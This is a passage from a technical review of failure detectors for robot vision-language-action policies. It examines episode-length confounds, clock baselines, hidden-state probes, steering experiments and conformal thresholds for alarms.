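| Reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Noise in the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Consistency of successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Every episode lasted at least five steps, so length gives nothing away in the last column. All four of its 95% intervals include 0.5.

The whole-rollout score is the highest value in the episode, so longer episodes tend to score higher even when the score is pure noise. Suppose the score at every step is drawn at random from the same distribution. A 28-step failure and a 13-step success have 41 scores in total, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The failure therefore has the higher maximum with probability 28/41, which gives this random score an AUROC of 0.68. A running total like STAC's favors long rollouts even more.

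Noise of this kind can't explain the values near 1 in the table. The scores may also have drifted upwards with time, or risen once the robot was stuck, in which case they detected a failure rather than giving early warning of it.

The five-step results don't show that the detectors are useless, because only 14 of the 500 episodes failed. With n failures and m successes, the AUROC of a meaningless score has a standard error of about

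√((n + m + 1)/(12nm))

which is 0.078 here. Anything between about 0.35 and 0.65 is therefore compatible with guessing. Li, Tan and colleagues themselves describe the result as a lack of statistical power.

### Comparing rollouts at the same moment

A five-step cut also hides any warning that appears later. To look further into the episode, Li, Tan and colleagues borrowed a method from survival analysis. At each step t, they keep only the rollouts that are still running and compare failures with successes using the scores up to t. A success that ended at step 11 is excluded from the comparison at step 12. The remaining rollouts have all run for the same number of steps, so a step counter has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

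They applied this to a harder version of the suite, with an extra mug in the scene, where 51 of 500 episodes failed. Disagreement across reworded instructions had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62 at each of the first seven steps, and every interval excluded 0.5. The other three detectors were no better than chance until about step 8. By about step 12, two of them, activation noise and chunk consistency, had overtaken rewording, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

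Some warning was therefore available from the first step, but it was weak. Using the first five steps of the rewording score to catch 80% of failures would also raise false alarms in 68% of successes. The intervals are also not adjusted for testing four detectors at seven different steps. The later results are stronger but harder to interpret, because they come from only 85 to 175 rollouts and the successes still running are unusually slow. A typical success is nearly over by step 12, so some of the failing robots may already have made their mistake by then.

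Larger disagreements between actions were not reliably better at predicting failure. Altering the image changed the actions four times as much as rewording the instruction did, but the resulting disagreement gave no early information about failure.

Li, Tan and colleagues did not test SAFE, STAC or token entropy, the main detectors from earlier sections. Their policy executed all eight actions of each chunk, so successive chunks did not overlap, and they had to compute the consistency score from the jump between the last executed action and the first action of the next chunk.

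### A clock as a rival detector

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) test how well a detector would do if it knew only how much time had passed. They replace the detector's score with the number of elapsed steps and keep its calibration and alarm rule the same.

Their example from a physical robot is Sentinel's chair-pushing trial. The ten successes ended between steps 12 and 24, and the ten failures between steps 40 and 84. Sentinel's calibration rule sets the clock's threshold at 22.2 steps. The detectors produce a score every four steps, so the clock raises its first alarm at step 24. It catches all ten failures and raises two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The versions of STAC score 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4o scores 0.95, but with 20 attempts its lead over the clock could easily be chance. Its alarms also come later, at step 38 on average.

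An operator could sensibly use such a rule. If the robot normally finishes by step 22 and is still pushing at step 24, something has probably gone wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues accept elapsed time as legitimate information, because a running robot always has access to it. But it is a mistake to credit images or hidden states for what a timer could have done. A timer can't warn of a failure until most successful attempts would have finished, which is often too late to rescue the attempt.

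The most that a clock could achieve can be calculated from rollout lengths alone. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successes that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failures. An alarm at step τ sounds in every rollout that lasts longer than τ. It catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and stays silent in F_S(τ) of the successes. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

½ × (1 + max_τ [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)])

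If 90% of successes and 10% of failures have ended by step 30, an alarm that flags every rollout still running at that step has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Li, Fan and colleagues calculated the highest balanced accuracy this kind of alarm could reach on each of 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the maximum length.

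They confirmed the cause with 816 new episodes from GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode ran for a fixed time and 0.965 when episodes stopped at success, with nothing else changed.

### FIPER against the clock

Li, Fan and colleagues also reran the code of FIPER, which combines scene novelty with action entropy, on FIPER's own five tasks. The table includes time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for catching a failure earlier. The last column covers only rollouts still running at a quarter of the task's maximum length, where the clock scores 0.5 by construction.

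| Task | Balanced accuracy: clock | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted: clock | Time-weighted: FIPER | FIPER at one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | too few successes |

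The clock's balanced accuracy matches or beats FIPER's on every task except Stacking. On that task, a few slow calibration rollouts pushed the clock's threshold so high that it never raised an alarm. A well-placed threshold would have scored 0.99.

FIPER does not simply flag long episodes. Most of its alarms come early, and only 21% of its correct alarms on PushT, and 3% on Stacking, came after the point by which 95% of calibration successes had finished. The clock baseline still does better on PushT because it raises false alarms in 6% of successes, compared with 56% for FIPER, while both catch at least 98% of failures.

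FIPER does better on time-weighted accuracy, where the clock never significantly beats it and is clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. Episode length still affects this measure, though. An alarm step chosen with knowledge of the test rollouts would beat FIPER on Stacking (0.65 versus 0.62) and PushT (0.57 versus 0.55).

Among rollouts still running at one quarter, FIPER is clearly better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but on PushT it doesn't beat chance at any point tested. STAC also loses most of its apparent skill on the simulated PushT rollouts released with Sentinel, where its balanced accuracy at one quarter is 0.49 to 0.63.

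The choice of test can change which detector looks best. On Sorting, Li, Fan and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over full rollouts and then at the one-quarter mark. The order reversed for 14 of the 15 pairs. Many of the differences are small, so the result casts doubt on ranking detectors by full rollouts but is weaker evidence for any particular new ranking.

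### What remains after accounting for time

Detectors still find some information about failure under these controls. Li, Fan and colleagues trained detectors on earlier GR00T episodes, froze them, and tested them on 416 new ones. Among rollouts of equal age, a detector that used the robot's state and actions had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.500 for one that used only the task and the time. A version that also used a score for unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.726. These figures are only descriptive, because one task had too few successes left for the planned test.

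A second test used 1,248 episodes of the same length from two tasks. Adding the image score raised AUROC by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), less than the 0.02 the team had set in advance as the smallest gain worth having.

The robot's movements carried information about the outcome beyond what elapsed time provided, and camera images added very little. But the policy chooses its movements from those same images, so the movements may already reflect much of what the images show. The test used a measure of image novelty, and a detector trained on the policy's hidden states could find more.

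Image scores can also be fragile. In Sentinel's chair-pushing trial, a novelty score computed from the first 12 steps, before any attempt had ended, separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94. Covering a quarter of each image with a black rectangle raised the novelty scores but lowered the AUROC to 0.33.

### Which published results could length affect?

The answer depends on how each study scored its rollouts. A "yes" in this table means episode length could have raised the score, not that it did.

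| Detector | How its developers scored it | Could length help? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Highest score up to the length of the task's shortest rollout | Not within a task |
| Sentinel's STAC | Running total, with an alarm at any step | Yes |
| FIPER | Alarm at any step | Yes, but less for time-weighted accuracy |
| Windowed token entropy (Tang and colleagues) | Highest window in the rollout | Yes |
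| PFD | Highest score in the rollout | Yes |
| Denoising acceleration | Alarm at any step | Yes |
| Hide-and-Seek | Alarm at any step | Yes |
| VLA-FAIL on real robots | Every rollout runs to the time limit | Not directly, but successful robots stand still at the end |
| VLA-TuG | A failure counts as caught only if the alarm comes in time | No |
| ActProbe | Highest score in the first quarter of the rollout | Depends on what "quarter" means |

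VLA-TuG's measure penalizes detectors that only track elapsed time, because late alarms get no credit in a failed rollout but still count as false alarms in a successful one.

SAFE-MLP's running total grows at every step, but in *SAFE* this growth does not help to rank attempts at the same task, because the developers cut every attempt to the same number of steps. Li, Fan and colleagues examined the effect of this cut on the 500 π0-FAST rollouts on LIBERO-10 that SAFE's developers released. Every failure ran to the limit of 104 steps and no success did. Cutting the rollouts lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.63 for the score based on the least likely token, and from 0.81 to 0.54 for the highest token entropy. The team did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors.

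When rollouts are cut to a common length, one quick success shortens the test for every attempt at that task. On four of the five FIPER tasks, the shortest rollout covers only 16% to 24% of the maximum length, so the test would miss most of a full-length rollout.

The cut also leaves a second leak when a test pools several tasks, because some tasks are harder than others and a detector can score well by recognizing the hard ones. In the same LIBERO-10 rollouts, a forecast based only on how often other attempts at the task failed has an AUROC of 0.84. This leak is harder to exploit on SAFE's held-out tasks, since the detector has no outcomes for them, but it could still recognize a scene that looks difficult. The tests on the Franka arm avoid both leaks because they use full-length rollouts and equal numbers of successes and failures for each task. SAFE-MLP did much worse on held-out tasks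 there than in simulation, though leaks may not be the only reason.

Huang and colleagues use ActProbe's highest score within the first quarter "of each rollout", which could mean a quarter of the rollout's actual length or of its time limit. Suppose a success takes 13 steps and a failure runs to a limit of 28. A quarter of the actual length is about 3 steps for the success and 7 for the failure, so pure noise would have an AUROC of 7/10, or 0.70. A quarter of the time limit is 7 steps for both, so noise would have an AUROC of 0.50. ActProbe's average of 0.738 on held-out tasks would be much more impressive in the second case. Its lead over SAFE depends less on the wording, because both detectors had the same window and SAFE-MLP's total would also gain from extra steps. A fair test of ActProbe's action features would also include a version with only its other two inputs, elapsed time and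 the instruction.

### A probe tested on near-copies of its training rollouts

Factors other than episode length can also make a detector look better in a test than it is. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained linear probes to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 20 attempts each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

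A logistic probe at layer 16 separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps of failed episodes with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler probe, based on the average difference between failed and successful episodes, scored 0.654. A measure of how much OpenVLA's actions changed when the image moved slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

When the team shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.689 without retraining. The probe had therefore learned something besides the black rectangle, but it performed much worse than it had when part of the image was covered. A third test, with altered colors, caused no failures, so it could not measure detection.

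Mahato and Ren call their result "retrospective separability" and give several reasons not to call it prediction:

- The training and test episodes used the same tasks, the same starting positions and the same random seed. The probe may have recognized scenes that it had almost seen before.
- Neighboring steps in a rollout are very similar, so thousands of steps provide much less evidence than thousands of separate attempts would.
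- Simple rules set the time of each failure, such as a held object falling by more than a set distance, and nobody checked the results. If no rule applied, the failure time was the end of the rollout.
- They trained the probe to recognize the last 20 steps before failure but tested it on the last 15.

The rule for failure times also makes elapsed time a confound again. When a failure has no other recorded cause, its last 15 steps always come just before the time limit, so a probe that could detect elapsed time or task progress from the activations would identify those steps easily. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe may be detecting progress.

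Despite the high AUROC, the layer-16 probe also warned often. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with normal images, it gave 3.32 warnings per normal episode. This rate comes from the same episodes that set the threshold, so it could be different on new ones. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of normal episodes in the main test. But an operator would still have to deal with about three interruptions per normal episode, and about ten when the images were covered.

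AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares pairs of steps, and an episode has hundreds of steps. If 1% of 300 ordinary steps set off separate alarms, the operator gets three false alarms, even though the detector classifies the other 297 steps correctly.

### Separating failure from task progress

A probe meant to detect success can also end up measuring progress. Late in a successful attempt, the mug is near the shelf, while in a failed one it may still be on the table. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes two checks for this. Its probes use the output of a world model, which predicts features of future images, instead of a VLA's hidden states, but the same checks would work for either.

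The world model was first trained on successful and failed episodes, then trained further to tell apart similar-looking moments from the two. The further training raised the failure probe's AUROC for whole episodes from 0.81 to 0.87. The increase could have come from better information about failure or only from better information about progress. A second probe tested this by distinguishing early from late moments in successful episodes only. Its AUROC barely changed with the further training, from 0.87 to 0.86, so a clearer signal of progress does not explain the increase. The model's features still reveal progress very well, though, and the failure probe could be relying on that information.

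The second check trains a probe only on the last 7.5 seconds before the mistake in failures and the last 30% of the attempt in successes. Because all these moments are late, the probe can't succeed just by telling early from late, yet its AUROC still rose from 0.78 to 0.87 with the extra training.

This matching helps, but it doesn't control for how much of the task is done. The last moments of a success show a nearly finished task, while a mistake can happen halfway through. If a robot drops a mug on the way to the shelf, a probe could pick out the moments before the drop just because the shelf is still empty. A stricter test would compare attempts at the same stage of the same task.

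Liu and colleagues come closer to this when they train the world model. They pair each successful moment with the most visually similar failure from the same task at nearly the same time step. Pairing at random within the task lowered the final policy's success rate from 85.7% to 78.3% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They attribute the drop to the model learning incidental differences between scenes.

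Almost all of the improvement from the extra training came after the first 35% of an attempt, closer to the mistake. Within that first 35%, the failure probe's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the training.

### Controls for a convincing test

To show that a detector foresees failure, a study would need to rule out each of these simpler explanations:

1. Run a clock through the same calibration and alarm rule, and report its score next to the detector's. The ceiling formula needs only the lengths of the rollouts, so researchers can also apply it to published data.
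2. Compare rollouts at the same time step, among those still running, and state how many successes and failures remain. Letting every rollout continue to a fixed time also works, provided that the score ignores what the robot does after it succeeds.
3. Calculate results separately for each task before averaging them, so that recognizing a hard task earns no credit.
4. Test on new starting positions and random seeds, and on new tasks if the detector is meant for them. Choose the layer, window and threshold on other data.
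5. Have people mark when each failure began, without seeing the detector's score, and count only alarms that come before that point. The alarm must also leave enough time for the robot or a person to respond.
6. Match successes and failures by stage of the task, and check how well the same features predict progress within successful attempts.
7. Compare a hidden-state detector with one that uses only elapsed time, the robot's position and its actions. Only an improvement over this simpler detector shows that the hidden states add something.
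8. Report false alarms per successful attempt as well as AUROC, with intervals calculated by resampling whole attempts. About 50 failures among 500 attempts are enough to tell an AUROC of 0.60 from guessing, but not to tell 0.60 from 0.65.

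## What the hidden states encode, and experiments that change them

A probe that separates failed attempts from successful ones may be decoding a prediction of failure already in the hidden states, or making its own prediction from other information there. Suppose a robot is lifting a mug, and its hidden state encodes the heights of the gripper and the mug. A probe trained on outcomes can learn that a high gripper and a low mug indicate failure, even if the policy never compares the two heights. The "failure zone" in *SAFE* is consistent with either explanation.

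*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar gap in vision-language models. Probes applied to the model's state just before it answered identified parts of the solution more easily than they predicted whether the answer would be right. The paper does not conclude that the model had solved the task internally.

### Decodable information and used information

Information in a hidden state is decodable if a probe can recover it, and the policy uses that information if changing it changes the action. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output layer computes the action as 3h₁. If h₂ is 1 after a missed grasp and 0 otherwise, a probe can detect every missed grasp from h₂, but changing h₂ would not change the action.

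Researchers have to change a policy's hidden states to find out which information in them it uses. One method is activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies to VLAs. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy the activations at one layer from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Another method is to shift the activations along the direction that a probe reads.

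*STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) found a large gap between what can be decoded from OpenVLA's hidden states and what affects its actions. They kept the image fixed and changed the object named in 600 LIBERO instructions, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. An action counted as changed if it shifted more than it did for 95% of harmless rewordings. Only 6.8% of the new object names changed the action, barely more than the 5% expected from rewording alone. When the instruction described the target by its position, the figure was 7.7%, yet a linear probe on OpenVLA's hidden states detected every change of target. Activation patching had little effect in a preliminary test, so Jin and colleagues do not claim to know where the information gets lost. The gap also varies between models. Octo, a smaller policy, changed its action for 42.7% of the new object names.

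### Reading task progress from π0.5

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for one likely ingredient of a failure forecast, the share of the task that remains. They label each moment t of a demonstration of length T with

τ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. At each layer, they average the hidden vectors of all tokens into one vector z and fit a linear probe, w·z + b. For a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on ten VLABench tasks, a probe on the first layer of the language model had an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Probes also found progress in the vision-language model that π0.5 started from, before any robot training, but less accurately.

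The team then changed the instruction but kept the same images. When "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's output barely changed, although the robot in the images had made no progress with the apple. The probe had probably relied only on the images.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a new probe at layer 10 on pairs of original and swapped instructions, labeling every swapped one as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² fell to 0.33. They count this as "strong decodability", although their definition requires a probe that handles changed inputs without retraining. The result shows that layer 10 contains enough information to tell a matching instruction from a mismatched one. But the policy doesn't act on that information. In all ten trials with a swapped fruit name, the robot still reached for the original fruit.

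To test whether the policy uses progress, they replaced z with

z + (Δ/‖w‖²) × w

which changes the probe's output by exactly Δ. With w = (3, 4) and Δ = 0.2, for example, the shift is (0.024, 0.032), and 3 × 0.024 + 4 × 0.032 = 0.2. They applied a shift worth 20% of the task at the first layer. If the policy used this direction, later layers should have registered the change and the robot should have acted as it would later in the task. Neither happened. Probes at the other 17 layers gave the same readings as before, and the actions stayed far from those later in the demonstration.

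This is evidence that the policy does not use that direction. The policy could still use progress, because the formula gives the smallest change that moves the probe by Δ, and later layers may use other parts of the vector. The team tested only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, on five demonstrations.

The probe can still work as a detector. If a task usually takes T̄ steps, the score at step t is

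V(t) = predicted τ − (1 − t/T̄)

At step 60 of a task that usually takes 100 steps, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe reads 0.7, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule. The detector can be trained without failed attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed the camera images partway through rollouts with noise, blur, color shifts or black patches, and tested whether detectors could tell these rollouts from undisturbed ones. On kinds of disturbance absent from SAFE-MLP's training, the progress detector had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP. On new tasks, SAFE-MLP had the higher AUROC, 0.917 to 0.851.

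The test measures how well the method detects disturbed images, which is not quite the same as detecting failure. The score V(t) would also rise with every step even if the probe always gave the same reading. Because the evaluation uses the highest score in each rollout, the episode-length confound applies. The comparison does not include a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so the probe's own contribution is unclear.

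### Sparse features with names

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for many ingredients at once. Their method, MIND, trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ α_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and α_i is the strength of feature i. The second term keeps most features at zero. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for any one vector.

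The names come from a fixed list of concepts, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true. It must meet both thresholds again on new episodes. Because the 5% threshold is low, one inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is false.

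To test whether the policy acts through a feature, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot ran. For 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions had almost no effect. In π0.5 the effect was reversed, and strengthening the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. The directions found by ordinary probes trained on labels also pointed slightly against the change that would have produced the movement. A feature can therefore predict a decision accurately even though strengthening it pushes the robot the other way. The researchers tested only features for decisions, so their results don't show what the policy does with a feature for a state such as a grasped bowl.

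For failure detection, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. In the basic version, a logistic model computes a score from this record. The table compares MIND's AUROC with that of a similar monitor that uses the full hidden state. The brackets give 95% intervals for the real-robot tasks, in which the robot put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stacked cups.

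| Policy and tasks | Named features | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real stove | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) | 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93) |
| π0.5, real cups | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.85) |

Restricting the monitor to named features lowers its accuracy only slightly, and each alarm comes with the concepts that caused it. For example, an alarm might show that the policy selected the action of closing the gripper before any feature for being near the bowl became active. The written explanations are less reliable, and gave the correct failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

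In simulation, MIND mostly detects failures that have already begun. Its median alarm for π0.5 came 10 steps after the attempt went wrong, compared with 158 steps for a rule that waited until an attempt had outlasted 95% of successes, so the monitor does more than track elapsed time. Episode length could still inflate the AUROCs. When the monitor was given only the opening frames on two tasks with another model, LingBot-VLA, its AUROCs were 0.58 and 0.72.

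The real stove task had 11 failures and 8 successes. With so few attempts, a score unrelated to success would have an AUROC between 0.23 and 0.77 about 95% of the time (standard error about 0.14). The small sample explains the wide intervals but probably not the low AUROCs. When Ahmed and colleagues drew equally small samples from OpenVLA's simulated attempts, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the difference to the operator stopping each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in the failed robot attempts show the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA.

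One monitor, which averages several scoring models, did better on the stove, with an AUROC of 0.84 and an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which is roughly when the attempt went wrong. The team fixed this monitor's design before fitting anything, but they report it as the best of several designs, and the interval does not account for that selection.

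### Accurate readings that follow the arm

A probe can be accurate without measuring the thing it is supposed to measure. When a robot opens a drawer, the drawer moves with the arm, so a probe can estimate the drawer's position from the arm's. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, separated the two in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. They trained linear probes on ordinary attempts, then set the drawer to six positions between 0 and 160 millimeters open while the robot held one pose, and repeated this for four poses. They did the same with a faucet. The gain is

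G = change in the probe's reading / change in the true position

A faithful probe has a gain of 1. The table shows averages over 12 new scenes per task.

| Task and model | Error, ordinary attempts | Error, staged scenes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 0.08 rad | 0.67 rad | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 0.06 rad | 0.65 rad | 0.05 |

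When the drawer moved 160 millimeters and the arm stayed still, the drawer position that a probe read from OpenVLA's hidden states changed by only about 24 millimeters. A predictor that used elapsed time and the robot's pose, without images, had an error of 1.5 millimeters on ordinary attempts. High accuracy on ordinary attempts therefore doesn't prove that a probe responds to the drawer.

This matters most for failures in which the arm makes its usual movements but the object doesn't move. In a follow-up with SmolVLA on LIBERO, seven attempts to open a drawer ended with it completely shut. At the last prediction, the probe's readings were between 97 and 125 millimeters open, so a failure detector that relied on them would have treated a shut drawer as mostly open.

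The probe may be at fault, rather than the hidden states. When the probe used only features from the part of the image showing the drawer, the gain rose to about 0.5 for both models. The staged scenes also combine arm and drawer positions that were not in the probes' training data. The pattern did not recur with a mug that could move freely, because the mug probe was inaccurate even on ordinary attempts.

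A low gain also does not mean that the policy will fail. On a stove task, the gain was about 0.01 and the policy succeeded in all 24 pilot attempts, so it either got the information another way or did not need it. The staged scenes helped predict failures on the LIBERO drawer task. Adding two measures of the probe's responses to a predictor based on the probe's initial error and the robot's position lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.171. Kim and colleagues could not show that these measures worked better than the probe's average error on the same scenes.

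### Repairing the hidden states

In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test three possible signals of failure in π0.5, then changed the most informative one, the action head's hidden states. The probes separated action chunks before a failure began from those afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.79 for vision features, 0.83 for the hidden states and 0.69 for the predicted actions. Both groups of chunks came from the same failed rollouts, so elapsed time or task stage could account for part of all three results.

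The lower figure for predicted actions suggests that some of the information in the hidden states is missing from the actions. The policy's last layer reduces each hidden vector from 1,024 numbers to 32, so it has to discard most directions, as the output layer in the earlier example discards h₂.

FailPatch inserts eight small networks just before that last layer. Each proposes a change to the hidden state, and a router picks one proposal or leaves the state alone. The original policy stays frozen. Training works as follows:

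1. Run the policy until there are 50 successes and 50 failures for each task, and have GPT-5.5 mark the chunk where each failure began.
2. Train the eight networks on successful demonstrations, so that the changed states still produce sensible movements.
3. For states from before a failure began, or from clean successes, train the router to make no change.
4. For states after a failure began, train the system to move towards the median of the 20 most similar states from successful attempts, with a penalty on large changes.

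On four simulated tasks with 100 trials each, average success rose from 49.5% to 60.5%. The same networks trained only on demonstrations reached 49.25%, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. Success also rose with the number of failed rollouts in the training data, from 53.0% with 10 per task to 58.5% with 30. On a physical two-armed robot, success rose from 37 of 90 trials to 52 of 90. The 95% interval for that improvement is about 2 to 31 percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested the methods in separate blocks, so changing conditions could have contributed to the improvement.

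The experiment shows that changing these hidden states can rescue attempts that would otherwise fail. This doesn't mean the original policy used the information about failure, because any large enough change just before the output layer can alter the robot's movement. The added router learned from labeled failures when to intervene, whereas the original policy had the same hidden states available and usually went on to fail.

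### Does the policy "know" that it is failing?

The best evidence that hidden states encode information about success comes from Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. They trained linear probes on 1,400 attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks to predict a value that is 0 throughout a failed attempt and rises to 1 at the end of a successful one. They then compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. A probe on π0.5 ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, so it was using more than the task and the elapsed time.

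The same probe could also improve the robot's choices. At each replanning step, π0.5 sampled 16 possible continuations, a simulator played out the first five actions of each, and the probe helped to pick one. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, while picking at random gave 33.7%. The policy's own samples included better moves, and its hidden states helped to identify them. OpenVLA's behavior changed when its features were strengthened, which shows that a policy uses some of what a probe can decode. These results make it plausible that a VLA distinguishes promising situations from hopeless ones and that this distinction affects its actions.

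Each part of that argument has a weakness. The value depends on how soon an attempt will finish, so some pairs may compare a fast success with a slow one. At step 50, a success that takes 80 steps has a value of 0.75 and one that takes 120 steps has a value of 0.50. Ordering such a pair correctly requires estimating progress but not predicting failure. The selection experiment also used the simulator's reward and success check, so its gains can't be attributed to the probe alone. Success hardly changed on a third task, opening a drawer.

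The signal also appears in models that were never trained to control robots, so much of what a probe finds may be information about the scene. On tasks held out from training, the best π0.5 probe had an R² of 0.55, while the general image models DINOv2 and CLIP both reached 0.51 and a random projection reached 0.39. Ahmed and colleagues probed the backbone of an untrained copy of π0.5. Their probes could still decode states and decisions on the stove task, with a median AUROC of 0.87, because the camera images and joint readings pass through the backbone.

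Failure also depends on what the person asked for. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the image, the probe scored the original goal higher in only 53.7% of pairs, and two other probes did so in slightly under half. Such a probe can be used to distinguish promising scenes from unpromising ones, but it would be poor at detecting whether the robot is reaching for the wrong mug.

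An outside classifier can often detect from a policy's hidden states that an attempt is failing, but it can often do the same from the camera images. None of these experiments shows that the policy "knows" it is failing in the stronger sense of representing its own coming failure and acting on it. A direct test would find a direction in the hidden states that separates failures from successes at the same stage of the same task, then strengthen it during normal attempts to see whether the robot stops or retries. If the policy uses this direction, weakening it after a missed grasp should make retries rarer. The controls would be random directions and directions for elapsed time and arm position.

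## From a score to an alarm: thresholds, false alarms and handing over control

A robot with a failure detector needs a rule for when to stop, retry or call for help based on the detector's running score. Most detectors in this field set a threshold on the score by conformal prediction, which uses recorded successes to limit false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

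### A single threshold

Suppose an operator has M successful rollouts and will accept false alarms in a share α of successes. The procedure is:

1. Find the highest score that each successful rollout reached.
2. Sort these M peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Take the peak in position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With M = 50 and α = 0.1, the position is 45.9, which rounds up to 46. If a new success comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. Because the method compares peaks, this limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole attempt. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) proves such a bound for STAC, whose running total always peaks at the end of the attempt.

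Rounding up matters when there are few calibration successes. With ten, the procedure uses the highest peak as the threshold, and the false alarm rate is at most 1/11, or 9%. Using the ninth peak, as a plain 90% quantile might suggest, would raise that limit to 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, uses an uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its false alarm rate as approximate. With eight successes, the number in Rao and colleagues' real-robot test, even the highest peak only guarantees a rate of at most 1/9, or 11%, so the procedure can't guarantee 10%.

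The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For any one set of 50 independent successes, the actual false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

### A threshold that changes with time

Scores often rise and fall with the stage of the task. A difficult grasp may produce a high score even in successful attempts, and a single threshold has to be high enough to allow for it. *SAFE* and Hide-and-Seek therefore use a time-varying threshold, called a conformal band:

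b_t = m_t + q × φ_t

The alarm threshold at time t is m_t + qφ_t, where m_t is the average score of successful rollouts at that time and φ_t is their typical spread. The multiplier q is chosen so that the required share of successful calibration rollouts stays below the threshold from start to finish. For example, suppose scores average 0.4 with a spread of 0.1 during the grasp, and 0.1 with a spread of 0.05 while the robot carries the object. With q = 2, the threshold is 0.6 during the grasp and 0.2 during the carry. A score of 0.3 during the carry therefore raises an alarm, which it would not do under a single threshold of 0.6.

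Setting each step's threshold at the 90% quantile of that step's scores is simpler, but it does not limit false alarms over the whole attempt. If 20 steps each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 88% of successful attempts would have at least one. Römer and colleagues compared all three kinds of threshold for FIPER, averaging over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
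|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Single conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

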